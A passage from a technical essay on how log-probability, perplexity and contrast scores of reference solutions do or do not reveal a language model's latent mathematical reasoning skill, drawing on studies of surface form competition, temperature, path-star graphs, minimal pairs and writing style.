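| ARC-Easy (school science tests) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

The choice of form can therefore raise or lower the same model's score by more than 20 percentage points, even though its probabilities don't change. The subtraction did best on most of the sixteen sets, but it came last of the three on HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that wrong HellaSwag options tend to be on topic but odd in themselves, so the score needs to reflect each option's coherence, which the subtraction partly cancels out. In ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases that are likely even before the model reads the question.

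"Surface Form Competition: Why the Highest Probability Answer Isn't Always Right" attributes the weakness of the total log-probability to surface form competition, in which different wordings of the same answer compete for a limited amount of probability. In one of its examples, a man wants to submerge himself in water, and the correct option is "whirlpool bath". A model may put much of its probability on "bathtub", which is an equally good answer but isn't one of the options. The same problem arises at every sentence of a worked solution, because each sentence can be worded in different ways.

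To test this explanation, they reversed the questions so that each option came first and the same text was scored after it. In one question, the options for why a bar closed are that it was crowded or that it was 3 AM. In the original order, GPT-3 gives "it was 3 AM" a log-probability of about −16 and the equally sensible "it was 3:30AM" about −20. In the reversed order, "the bar closed" is scored after one of the times and gets about −12 with either. Because the scored text is now the same for every option, the total, the mean and the subtraction must all pick the same option.

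Holtzman and colleagues conclude that surface form competition is the main reason the total does worse, but their figures give this only mixed support. Reversing the questions raised the total's accuracy for four of the eight model sizes, left it unchanged for one and lowered it for three, including the largest, where it fell from 85.2% to 83.6%. Reversal also makes some sentences less natural, which may hide part of the benefit.

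Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, use the total probability of the listed options to bound how much competition could matter. If the top option has 0.55 and the next has 0.35, other wordings can hold at most 0.10. Adding all of that to the second option would raise it only to 0.45, so competition can't have changed the choice. When they showed instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of predictions on each of three data sets.

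However, removing the competition did not always help. Showing the options put more probability on them but reduced accuracy for some models trained only to predict the next token. For models that did benefit from seeing the options, the subtraction generally reduced accuracy. Wiegreffe and colleagues also point out that subtraction penalizes an answer that fits many questions, because the model assigns it a high probability even without a specific question.

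Their limit is uninformative for a long reference solution, because almost all of the model's probability is on other texts, and any amount of that probability could be on correct solutions without violating the limit. None of the four forms can determine that amount from a single text.

An experiment in *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Natural Language Understanding and Generation* (Whitehouse, 2024) gives a more direct reason not to read a poor score as missing skill. It tested a model that answers multiple-choice questions about images. Before further training, picking the option with the lowest perplexity gave 24.5% accuracy, about the same as guessing among four options. Letting the model write an answer and picking the option with the most similar word representation gave 56.2%. After training on such questions, perplexity gave 74.3% and matching gave 65.3%. Before that training, the model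 seems to have had useful knowledge that its perplexity ranking did not reveal. However, matching can pick the right option because of a loose similarity between words, so some of the 56.2% may not reflect real understanding.

### Formulas that differ in print

A reader also has to check what a paper means by a familiar name. The formula for perplexity in Whitehouse divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, like the one from Yue and colleagues in the first section. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Open Knowledge for Advancing Task Expertise in Large Language Models*, print it without the division:

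$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\left(-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_t\right)=\frac{1}{P(y\mid x)}.$$

By this formula, the shirt solution has a perplexity of 27.8 instead of 2.3. Yang and colleagues add up the perplexities of a few example solutions to help choose among fine-tuned models. With the printed formula, a solution with a negative log-probability of 10 nats adds about 22,000 to the sum and one with 24 nats adds about 26 billion, so the ranking would depend almost entirely on the least probable solution. The missing division may be an error in the paper's text that isn't in the code.

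*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares several such scores as rewards for training. One of them averages the token probabilities without taking logarithms, so a single very unlikely token barely lowers it. Suppose 39 tokens of a 40-token text are certain and the last has a probability of 0.001, while every token of another 40-token text has a probability of 0.84. Both texts have a total log-probability of about −7 nats, but their average token probabilities are 0.975 and 0.84.

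The order of averaging and taking logarithms also matters when a model writes its own working before it scores the reference answer. If the answer has a probability of 0.5 after one working and 0.0005 after another, the average probability is 0.25, and its logarithm is −1.4. Averaging the two logarithms instead gives −4.1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.016. Averaging the logarithms gives the lower value whenever the probabilities differ. Kwiatkowski and colleagues use a single working for an estimate that takes little compute, and average the probabilities over 32 workings for a more precise one. The two estimates are not interchangeable, even for the same model and answer.

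### The same solution before and after training

Most of these difficulties disappear when a researcher scores one solution under a base model and its RLVR descendant. Reinforcement learning normally leaves the tokenizer alone, so both models read the same $T$ tokens and $B$ bytes. If they also get the same prompt, the total, the mean and bits per byte all agree about which model finds the solution more likely. The simplest thing to report is the difference

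$$\log P_{\text{after}}(y^*\mid x)-\log P_{\text{base}}(y^*\mid x).$$

A difference of 3 nats means that training made the model about 20 times as likely to write that text. The difference can still come mostly from wording, but no adjustment for length can change its sign. Subtracting the solution's score without the problem in the prompt can change the sign, because training may have changed that score too.

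Averaging over several solutions brings the length problem back. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report two averages. Their per-token average adds up the log-probabilities of all the answers and divides by the total number of tokens, while their per-answer average takes each answer's own mean first and then averages those. Suppose there are two reference solutions, one of 50 tokens and one of 1,000:

| | Base model | After training |
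|---|---|---|
| Short solution, nats per token | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Long solution, nats per token | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Per-token average | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Per-answer average | 0.65 | 0.47 |

The solutions became less likely by the per-token average but more likely by the per-answer average. The long solution supplies 95% of the tokens, so it dominates the per-token average. The per-answer average counts both solutions equally, and the short one changed more. Neither average shows that one solution became more likely and the other less likely, so a paper should report the change for each problem as well as the average.

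Comparing two different sets of texts is even harder. A model may have a lower perplexity on long responses than on short human solutions because long responses repeat themselves and their later tokens have more context. Perplexity can therefore be low on texts the model would almost never write, since small losses per token add up over a long trace.

### Temperature

A log-probability normally describes the model at temperature 1, while Yue and colleagues and Wu and colleagues sampled at 0.6. At temperature $\tau$, a token with an original probability of $q_i$ gets

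$$q_i^{(\tau)}=\frac{q_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j q_j^{1/\tau}},$$

where the sum runs over every possible next token. A temperature below 1 can push the score of a reference solution and the chance of solving the problem in opposite directions.

A 200-token solution might have two possible tokens at every position. At 199 positions, the choice affects only the wording, and the reference uses the likelier token, which has probability 0.9. At the remaining position, the reference uses the token the solution needs, which has probability 0.1, and the other token leads to a wrong answer. At temperature 1, the log-probability of the reference is −23.3 nats and the model solves the problem 10% of the time. Lowering the temperature to 0.6 raises the probability of each of the reference's 199 wording tokens to 0.975 and reduces that of the necessary token to 0.025. The log-probability improves to −8.7 nats,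 which makes this exact text about two million times as likely, but the success rate drops to 2.5%.

If the necessary token were the more likely one, the lower temperature would raise the success rate instead. The effect therefore differs between problems. It also differs between models, because lowering the temperature changes the probabilities much less when one token already has nearly all the probability than when several tokens share it. Adjusting a score from temperature 1 to another temperature requires the probabilities of all possible tokens at each position, not just the reference token.

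Someone who can run the model can avoid the mismatch by scoring the reference at the temperature used for sampling. But top-p may discard a token that the reference contains, which makes the score minus infinity, so it is simpler to sample at temperature 1 without discarding any tokens. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report success rates both at temperature 1 and with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Only the success rate at temperature 1 comes from the same distribution as an ordinary log-probability.

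## Does the score show whether the model can take the decisive step?

Most tokens in a worked solution copy quantities from the problem, carry out arithmetic or join sentences. A score that weights all tokens equally mostly measures how well the model predicts these routine tokens, and the decisive step may barely affect it.

Suppose two models score the same 200-token solution. Model A gives each of the 199 routine tokens a probability of 0.95 and the decisive token 0.001. Model B gives each routine token 0.90 and the decisive token 0.5.

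| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine tokens (nats) | −10.2 | −21.0 |
| Decisive token (nats) | −6.9 | −0.7 |
| Total (nats) | −17.1 | −21.7 |
| Perplexity | 1.09 | 1.11 |

Model A has the lower perplexity and is about 94 times as likely as model B to write this exact text, but model B is 500 times as likely to take the decisive step. If changing the routine tokens only rewords the solution, and any change to the decisive token leads to a wrong answer, model B solves the problem half the time and model A solves it once in a thousand attempts.

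If model A's probability for the decisive token rose from 0.001 to 0.5, its success rate would rise from 0.1% to 50%, but its perplexity would fall only from 1.09 to 1.06. In a 2,000-token solution with the same probabilities for the routine tokens, perplexity would fall from 1.056 to 1.053, a difference few people would notice or think important.

### What teacher forcing gives away

Teacher forcing supplies the decisive step when the model predicts every later token, so a step the model would not have taken lowers the score only at the tokens that state it. For example, if a geometry problem depends on drawing an extra line through one corner, a model that would never have drawn the line may still assign high probability to the sentences about similar triangles that follow. High probabilities after the step show that the model can follow the idea through, which is a different skill from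 finding it.

A researcher can measure how much depends on a step by comparing the model's chance of finishing correctly just before and just after it. In the shirt example, counting only the two correct expressions given earlier, a model that has written "80" finishes correctly with probability 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.135. After it also writes the division sign, the probability is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a long solution, the researcher can estimate both probabilities by sampling many continuations from each point. If the chance was already high before the step, the model has another way to reach the answer, and a low probability for the reference's step matters little.

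The text before the decisive step can also reveal it. A solution that opens with "We argue by contradiction", or proves a lemma that is useful for only one purpose, already contains much of the idea before stating it. The tokens that state the idea may then get high probability, while the model's difficulty shows up as a low probability on an earlier, ordinary token such as "We" or "Let".

### The path-star experiment

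In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a task in which the decisive step is a single known token. Each problem is a graph of numbered nodes, with several arms leading out from a central start node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, then the numbers of the start node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It must then write the path from start to goal. The only choice is the first node after the start, which determines the arm. The model can find each later node by looking up the one connection that leads outward from the node before it. The task is easy to solve backward, because only one path leads from the goal to the start.

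Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and the recurrent model Mamba on 200,000 problems of one shape at a time. On new problems of the same shape, the models did no better than picking an arm at random. With five-node paths, accuracy was between 48.5% and 49.8% for two arms, between 19.1% and 20.2% for five, and between 8.1% and 10.3% for ten. When given a randomly chosen first node, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time on these graphs, whether or not it led to the goal. Given the correct first node, the small transformer almost always completed the path, even when the path was 40 nodes long.

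A model that splits its probability evenly between two arms and then follows the connections perfectly would give a correct 40-node path a perplexity of 1.02. The total log-probability, −0.69 nats, does show the even split, because the correct path can be written in only one way, unlike an ordinary written solution.

Bachmann and Nagarajan blame teacher forcing during training. Because the model is given each correct node before it predicts the next, it can fit nearly the whole path by looking up single connections. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was following its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned this shortcut, only the first node still trains it to search backward, and that is too little for it to learn the search. Training on reversed paths brought accuracy close to 100% on almost every shape. Hiding the earlier nodes of the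 path during training let GPT-2 Large solve four of six shapes, but the small transformer solved only the simplest and Mamba solved none. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) also describes hiding nodes as an inconsistent remedy.

A later paper, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025), disputes the explanation. Frydenlund got small transformers to learn the task with ordinary next-token training after minor changes, such as mixing graphs of different sizes or sometimes naming a node partway along the arm as the target. Some of these changes leave the shortcut available, so the shortcut alone can't explain the failure. Frydenlund argues that models need practice on smaller versions of the same search, which the original task doesn't provide. None of the changes kept working as the graphs grew.

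Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that next-token training stayed at 50% accuracy on two-arm graphs however much data they used. When they also trained the model to predict one further token, accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples, although the model still wrote its answers one token at a time. On trees that branch at every node, where the shortcut doesn't work, next-token training began to succeed, but training to predict several tokens still did better in most settings. Multi-token training scored 64.9% on an arithmetic game called Countdown, against 60.3% for next-token training, and 87.5% against 10.4% on a set of logic puzzles. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) still uses path-star graphs as a test on which next-token models struggle.

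The dispute over causes is about how models learn, and it doesn't affect what the experiment implies for scoring. A model can predict nearly every token of a correct solution almost perfectly and still choose at random at the decisive step. The experiment doesn't establish how often this happens with written mathematics. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text.

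### Scoring a solution against a near copy

One way to isolate the decisive step is to compare the correct solution with a near copy that goes wrong there. Let $s$ be the text that both versions share before the step, $c$ the correct step and $w$ the wrong one. The contrast is

$$\Delta=\log P(c\mid x,s)-\log P(w\mid x,s).$$

The shared text cancels exactly in this contrast, and most of the effect of style also cancels if the two steps are worded similarly. Suppose that at the decisive token of the 200-token solution, the most tempting wrong token has probability 0.6 under model A and 0.2 under model B. The contrast between the correct token and this wrong one is then −6.4 nats for model A and +0.9 for model B, so model B ranks above model A, the reverse of their ranking by perplexity.

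The near copy has to be wrong. Changing 80 / 0.8 to 80 × 1.25 changes the method but leaves the answer correct, whereas 80 × 1.2 is a suitable wrong version. If the model gives "1.2" a probability of 0.8 after "80 ×", the wrong expression has a total probability of 0.252, compared with 0.036 for the reference, and the contrast is −1.95 nats.

Where the scoring stops also matters. If both versions continue with "so the original price was 100 dollars", the log-probabilities of those words don't cancel, because 80 × 1.2 is 96 and the model may give the sentence a lower probability after the wrong expression. The correct version could then score higher overall even if the model gives the wrong step itself a higher probability. Because that comparison partly measures whether the model's predictions reflect an earlier mistake, a researcher interested only in the step should stop scoring where it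 ends.

The method comes from linguistics, where researchers compare minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one critical feature. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". They compared the probabilities of the two sentences directly and also prompted each model to say which was better. Across six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families, the direct comparison nearly always did at least as well as the prompts. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong reply to such a prompt can't establish that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

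Hu and Levy suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its replies to prompts as its performance, a distinction linguists make for people. They cite the linguist Roni Katzir, who rejects the distinction for language models and holds that their behaviour directly reflects their competence. Hu and Levy's experiments can't settle that disagreement, but they show that a model's probabilities can separate good sentences from bad ones when its replies don't. The experiments used only three kinds of prompt, without worked examples, and models that are now old. Grammar is also an easier case than mathematics, since a reader can judge a sentence without working through any steps.

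### Preferring the right step and producing it

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, more directly compared choosing an answer with producing one. They gave thirteen open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters puzzles about digit patterns and trick questions. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. How much is the coat? In the production test, the model wrote an answer. In the forced-choice test, Hu and Frank compared the probabilities the model gave to fixed options, which for the coat would be the correct $1.50 and the tempting $3.

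Models generally did better at forced choice than at production, and the advantage tended to be smaller in larger models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for the digit puzzles but not for the trick questions. Hu and Frank also followed a 7-billion-parameter model through training and found that forced choice improved earlier than production. They interpret these results as evidence that producing an answer makes extra demands, which can hide what a smaller model is able to do.

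Chance explains part of the gap, because a model that guesses between two options is right half the time, while one that writes random digits is almost never right. The trick questions also show that a preference for the correct answer may not reflect skill. The smaller models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they had a much stronger preference for other, atypical answers. The larger models strongly preferred the tempting answer. Comparing only the correct and tempting answers makes the smaller models look better at resisting the trick, but more likely they were too weak at subtraction to favor $3.

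The contrast is the logarithm of the ratio of the correct step's probability to the wrong step's, so it doesn't show how large either probability is. If the correct step has a probability of one in a million and the wrong one has one in a hundred million, the contrast is +4.6 nats, but the model would take the correct step only once in a million attempts. A second model that gives the correct step 0.3 and the wrong one 0.4 has a negative contrast, yet it takes the correct step in three attempts out of ten. On the sampling reading of latent skill, the second model is far more capable. The first model's preference could still be useful if something else proposed the candidate steps and the model only had to rank them.

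Hu and Frank mention a contrary result by West and colleagues, who found that models were better at producing answers than at choosing among them. Hu and Frank suggest that the wrong options in that work were deliberately hard to tell from the right ones. If so, the size of the gap depends heavily on who writes the wrong options, and the result of a contrast likewise depends heavily on who writes the near copies.

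### Probability on the wrong options

Even the exact probability of the correct option may not show whether a model gets a question right. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, give the example of a four-option question whose correct option has a probability of 0.4. The model gets the question right if the other three options share the remaining 0.6 equally, because the correct option is then the most likely, but gets it wrong if one wrong option has all 0.6.

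How the wrong options divide the probability may or may not matter, depending on how the model's answer is chosen. The example assumes a test that always takes the most likely option. At temperature 1, the model picks the correct option 40% of the time in both cases. At temperature 0.6, it does so 51% of the time when the wrong options share the remaining 60%, and 34% of the time when one wrong option has all of it. A researcher who reports the probability of a decisive token should therefore also report the probabilities of its main rivals.

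Schaeffer and colleagues studied how this affects forecasts across five model families and twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they measured the correlation between models' scores and the compute used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the correct answer. The share fell to 40% when they divided that answer's probability by the total for all the listed options, and it fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong. The probability of the wrong options also usually rose with training compute, and could vary by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the correct answer.

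The plain log-probability of a correct answer improves smoothly as models grow, partly because it ignores the alternatives. Comparing the correct answer with the alternatives is closer to what decides the model's answer, but it is likely to be less reliable for predicting what a larger model will do. The answers tested were mostly short ones to multiple-choice questions. At a step in a written proof, the wrong options are too open-ended to list in full.

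### Weighting the tokens that matter

A simple remedy is to give each token a weight $w_t$ and compute

$$S=\frac{\sum_t w_t\log q_t}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Equal weights give the ordinary per-token mean. In the 200-token example, if every other token has a weight of 1, model B moves ahead once the decisive token's weight exceeds about 1.73. This small adjustment corrects the ranking here, but similarly small ones could let someone reverse many close comparisons by choosing the weights after seeing the scores.

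The token weights could come from a person who marks the important steps, from another model, as in the forecasting method rBridge, or from the positions where reinforcement learning changes the probabilities most. Giving more weight to the tokens to which the tested model assigns the lowest probability is less promising, because many of them will be unusual words or arbitrary variable names. Each model would also have its own weights, so scores would not be comparable between models.

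In *Stepwise Perplexity-Guided Refinement for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Cui, He and colleagues (2025) select whole steps instead. They call a step critical if removing it raises perplexity a lot. To test this, they removed steps from the worked examples in a prompt, had an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model solve new problems, and compared the perplexity of its output with its accuracy. Lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, with correlations of −0.69 for linear equations, −0.997 for derivatives and −0.85 for time differences. The reported p-values imply only about seven to ten data points per task.

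These correlations concern text that the model wrote itself, and a model may well be less certain when it is going wrong, so they are not evidence that the perplexity of a supplied reference solution predicts accuracy. Cui and colleagues do score supplied reasoning when they shorten solutions before training on them, but their aim there is to save tokens. For the linear equations, they cut the examples in the prompt from seven steps to four. Most of the models kept about the same accuracy, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost some, so one model may need steps that another can do without.

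The method can also flag steps that aren't decisive. In one of its examples, 40 students belong to a class and a tenth of them are absent. Removing the sentence that computes 40 − 4 = 36 makes the next line hard to predict, because that line uses the number 36 and nothing before it now explains where 36 came from. The sentence therefore counts as important, although a model that can subtract would easily write it. Removal measures how much the later text relies on a step, while the step's own log-probability measures how likely the model was to write it at that point. The later text can rely heavily on a likely step, or very little on an unlikely one.

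Letting the model continue from before and after each step is a more direct test, because it measures the step's effect on the final answer. With 20 steps and 100 continuations from each boundary, it takes about 2,000 partial attempts per problem, which removes much of the compute advantage that made scoring attractive. Even if all 100 continuations from just before the step fail, the model's chance of success from that point could still be up to 3%, by the $3/k$ rule.

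## How much of a low score is due to writing style?

Even the decisive step can have a low probability because of how the author wrote it. Most published solutions were written after the author had solved the problem, and they look quite different from current models' reasoning traces.

### Finished solutions and reasoning traces

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025), former mathematics competitors wrote solutions to 50 problems as training data. People usually solve a problem informally and write up the solution afterwards, often stating conclusions before the steps that support them. For example, a person may first claim that a triangle is equilateral and then prove it, whereas a model's trace might establish that angles A and B are equal, then that B and C are equal, and only then conclude that the triangle is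 equilateral. Published solutions also tend to skip steps the author considers routine and leave out failed attempts.

Each of these habits can lower the log-probability of a solution to a problem the model solves easily. Suppose the model gives "equilateral" a probability of 0.05 before any argument about the angles and 0.95 after it. Putting the conclusion first then lowers the score by about 2.9 nats, although the proof that follows may become a little easier to predict. Leaving out checks and false starts also lowers the score. A model that tends to check its work might give a probability of 0.3 to starting a check after each sentence. Each sentence without a check then loses −ln 0.7 = 0.357 nats, so a twenty-sentence solution with no checks loses 7.1 nats, as much as a single decisive step with a probability of 0.0008.

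Du and colleagues tried to close the gap by revising the human solutions. In the first version, the volunteers explained their thinking at length. The second added headings such as "But wait...", the third added simple special cases, and the fourth put the steps in the order someone might discover them. Du and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on each version and tested it on 256 competition problems. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the base model on traces that a reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, had written for the same 50 problems. In the table, maj@64 is the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 attempts.

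| Training data (50 solutions each) | Average tokens | pass@1 | maj@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, first version | 2,679 | 5.51% | 15.23% |
| Human, second version | 2,840 | 5.04% | 13.28% |
| Human, third version | 3,088 | 3.88% | 10.94% |
| Human, fourth version | 3,171 | 4.47% | 13.28% |
| QwQ traces with correct answers | 3,444 | 19.29% | 33.59% |
| QwQ traces with wrong answers | 3,303 | 21.21% | 33.59% |

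None of the revisions helped. Stock phrases don't seem to explain the gap, because deleting the ten most common phrases of reflection from the QwQ traces left pass@1 at 18.70%. Correctness doesn't explain it either, since traces with wrong answers worked about as well. Du and colleagues suspect that the model learns a consistent structure from the traces, and that the human solutions varied too much from author to author. Their experiments measured accuracy after training, not the probability of the solutions, and used only 50 human solutions and one base model. Still, the results make it doubtful that adding a few phrases can turn a human solution into something a model would write.

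Training on human solutions can make a model much worse at solving problems. In *ExpRL*, Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on reference solutions to hard problems. They describe these solutions as typically human-written and often very different in style from model traces. The model's pass@1 on the 2025 AIME fell from 46.46% to 6.00%, and its pass@16 from 72.32% to 30.95%. Fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the training text, so the references almost certainly had a higher log-probability under the fine-tuned model, even though it solved far fewer problems. When Xiang and colleagues used the references only to grade the model's own attempts during reinforcement learning, pass@1 rose to between 50% and 52%, so the mathematics in the references probably didn't cause the drop.

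### Format, wording, detail and method

A reference solution can differ from the model's own solution in format and notation, wording, amount of detail and method. Format includes typesetting commands, step labels and whether the final answer goes in a box. A low probability caused by format or wording does not indicate whether the model can solve the problem. Detail and method are related to skill, but a low probability caused by either may or may not reflect a lack of skill.

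A reference solution might go straight from x² + 4x − 21 = 0 to the roots 3 and −7. If the model would skip the factorization only one time in ten, and would then get the roots right six times in ten, the jump has a probability of 0.06 and lowers the log-probability by 2.8 nats. Of these, 2.3 come from the model's tendency to write out the factorization, and only 0.5 from its difficulty in finding the roots without it. Even those 0.5 nats measure mental arithmetic, which the model may not need if it normally factors first. But if the skipped passage contains a lemma that the model could not prove, the low probability reflects a real gap in skill, and the reference's tokens alone don't show which case applies.

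The choice of method raises a similar problem. If a model assigns a probability of 0.01 to the sentence that introduces coordinates in a geometry solution, it has little chance of success when only coordinates work. The low probability means little, though, if the model usually reaches the answer through angles. An evaluator can learn more by adding "use coordinates" to the prompt and sampling some attempts. Success would show that the model can carry out the method but seldom chooses it, which counts as latent skill on the elicitation reading. It wouldn't show that the model could have found the method unaided.

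### How much can wording change the score?

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama-2-13B-chat to measure the perplexity of human and model-written answers to the same mathematics, common-sense and programming questions. Answers by GPT-4, Claude 3.5 and the two scoring models all had lower perplexity than the human ones. Length may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4's algebra answers were about twice as long as the human ones, and a more detailed explanation can make each token easier to predict.

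To isolate the effect of wording, Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude paraphrase their own answers, then sorted the versions into lower- and higher-perplexity sets. For GPT-4's algebra answers, Mistral's average perplexity was 2.10 in the lower-perplexity set and 4.66 in the higher-perplexity set. For Claude's, it was 2.24 and 8.98. If a 200-token answer and its paraphrase have perplexities of 2.10 and 4.66, their log-probabilities differ by about 160 nats. With Claude's figures, the difference is nearly 280. A model that solves a problem 60% of the time and one that solves it once in a thousand attempts differ by only 6.4 nats in their log-probability of success.

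The sorting makes these gaps larger than they would be between two randomly chosen paraphrases, and some paraphrases may have changed more than the wording. Both scoring models are also small and old by current standards. But even if ordinary rewording had a tenth of the effect, it would still be larger than the 6.4 nats. A low score on a single human solution is therefore very weak evidence of missing skill, unless other evidence shows that style isn't the cause.

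### Students' errors in RealMath-Eval

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether restyling makes human reasoning more predictable. Their benchmark contains 224 expert-marked exam answers by high-school students and is mainly meant to test language models as graders. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, was off by at least two marks on 28.7% of the students' answers, but on only 12.8% of other models' answers to the same problems. Mao and colleagues wondered whether this was because the students' reasoning was less familiar to the graders.

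They took the passages where answers had lost marks, used a language model to split each passage into single steps, and ran a separate model, Qwen3-8B, over the steps. At the end of each step, this model gives a probability to every possible next token. The "logical likelihood" of the next step $s_{k+1}$ is the highest of those probabilities among all the tokens the step contains:

$$\mathrm{LL}(s_k\to s_{k+1})=\max_{t\,\in\,s_{k+1}}P(t\mid s_0,\dots,s_k).$$

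If the next step is "so x = 5" and the model gives 0.02 to "so", 0.15 to "x" and less to the other tokens, the step's likelihood is 0.15, even though "x" isn't the first token. A passage's score is the highest likelihood among its steps.

This measure is very different from a log-probability. It uses only the model's predictions for the first position of each step, and long passages have more chances to reach a high value. As defined, the context includes the earlier steps of the passage but not the problem. Mao and colleagues chose the maximum because connectives and formatting make up much of a derivation, and a few mathematical tokens may determine whether a step is predictable. As a check, they computed the ordinary perplexity of each step and repeated both measurements with two other models.

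| Scoring model | Measure | Students | Students, restyled | Model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Likelihood | 0.110 | 0.060 | 0.327 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Likelihood | 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.370 |
| InternLM3-8B | Likelihood | 0.141 | 0.091 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-8B | Perplexity | 90.0 | 260.7 | 16.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 25.4 | 400.8 | 11.2 |
| InternLM3-8B | Perplexity | 10.6 | 79.6 | 6.5 |

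For the restyled version, a language model put the students' work into textbook form, with formal phrases, standard notation and labels such as "Step 1". It was told to keep every error and omission. If informal writing were the main reason for the students' low likelihoods, restyling should have moved them toward those of the model-written solutions. Instead, the likelihoods fell by between a third and a half, and perplexity rose under all three scoring models.

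Mao and colleagues conclude that surface reformatting does not remove the gap, and their figures support this for the kind of reformatting they tested. However, the scoring models would not necessarily write in textbook form, and the comparison answers weren't in that style either, because the models that wrote them were told to answer as high-school students. New labels and notation may have been harder to predict than the students' own words. This one change of style did not help, but style may still explain part of the original gap.

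The experiment has even less bearing on latent skill because the passages contain errors. A model that is good at algebra should give a low probability to a student's algebra mistake, so a low likelihood here could indicate skill. The model-written errors may be more predictable because language models tend to make similar mistakes. Mao and colleagues also didn't compare the scoring models' likelihoods with how well those models solved the problems.

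Mao and colleagues also tested whether restyling helps graders. They restyled 72 answers that Gemini 3 Pro had misjudged by at least two marks and ran the grader again. It was still off by at least two marks on 64 of them and matched the expert's mark on two. Because all 72 were chosen for their large grading errors, a second grading might have improved a few even without restyling. The fall from 0.110 to 0.060 comes from the separate likelihood measurements, not from this grading experiment.

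### Asking the model to rewrite the reference

The model under test can instead rewrite the reference in its own style. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this to prepare training data in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They gave Llama-2-7b-chat each problem and its reference answer, and told it to write its own response using the reference as a guide. For mathematics, they kept a rewrite only if its final answer matched the reference, and otherwise used the original.

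Training on the original answers to grade-school problems lowered the model's win rate in a test of general helpfulness from 66% to 23%, while training on the rewrites left it at 67%. The model trained on the rewrites also did slightly better on the mathematics, with 34.4% accuracy against 31.9%. This suggests that the rewrites were closer to what the model would ordinarily write. The evidence is indirect, because Yang and colleagues measured the shift from the model's outputs before and after training and did not compare the perplexity of the two sets of answers.

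A weak model may be unable to rewrite a solution without introducing errors. Ren and colleagues gave Mistral the human solutions and two example rewrites. Only 73.7% of its rewrites of grade-school solutions and 24% of its rewrites of algebra solutions passed an automatic check of the answer. Discarding the failures probably leaves a sample skewed toward easier problems, and latent skill is hardest to measure on difficult ones.

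Ren and colleagues also tried having GPT-4 correct the model's own attempt with as few changes as possible. Mistral's average perplexity was 2.47 on its own corrected attempts, compared with 3.81 on answers GPT-4 wrote from scratch. It was 3.51 on corrected attempts from Llama, so there is no single model style to aim for. Reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Claude can likewise differ in perplexity under the same model. GPT-4 often failed to correct the attempts properly, so its corrections also need to be checked. The low perplexity mostly reflects text that the tested model wrote itself, and only the few tokens that GPT-4 changed provide information about the missing skill.

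Rewriting can also add help that the original lacked. In the shirt example, the model gives the division sign a probability of only 0.1. Suppose a rewrite first explains, in twelve tokens, that a 20% discount leaves 80% of the price. The model gives one of those tokens a probability of 0.1 and the other eleven 0.9 each, and it then gives the division sign 0.8. If the other probabilities stay the same, perplexity falls from 2.3 to 1.3. The total log-probability also falls, from −3.3 to −4.7 nats, so the model is less likely to write the longer solution than the original. The rewrite has moved the difficulty from the division sign to the explanation, and anyone who looks only at perplexity or at the division sign will think the model is closer to solving the problem.

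A rewriting model can also supply a missing lemma, a hint about which case to try first, or an easier method. This can happen even when the tested model does the rewriting, if the reference is in its prompt. Xiang and colleagues found that showing a model the reference changed its predictions much more than reinforcement learning did. Researchers should therefore remove the reference from the prompt when scoring the rewrite, and compare the rewrite with the reference step by step.

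A model told to preserve a solution's content may still change it. Du and colleagues had a model add reflection to the human solutions while keeping the original text, but one of their two prompts reduced the average length from 3,171 to 1,367 tokens. Training on the shorter version raised pass@1 from 4.47% to 10.03%. The gain may come from the version's more consistent structure, but the rewrite removed so much text that it is hard to call purely stylistic.

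### Worked examples and wrong solutions as controls

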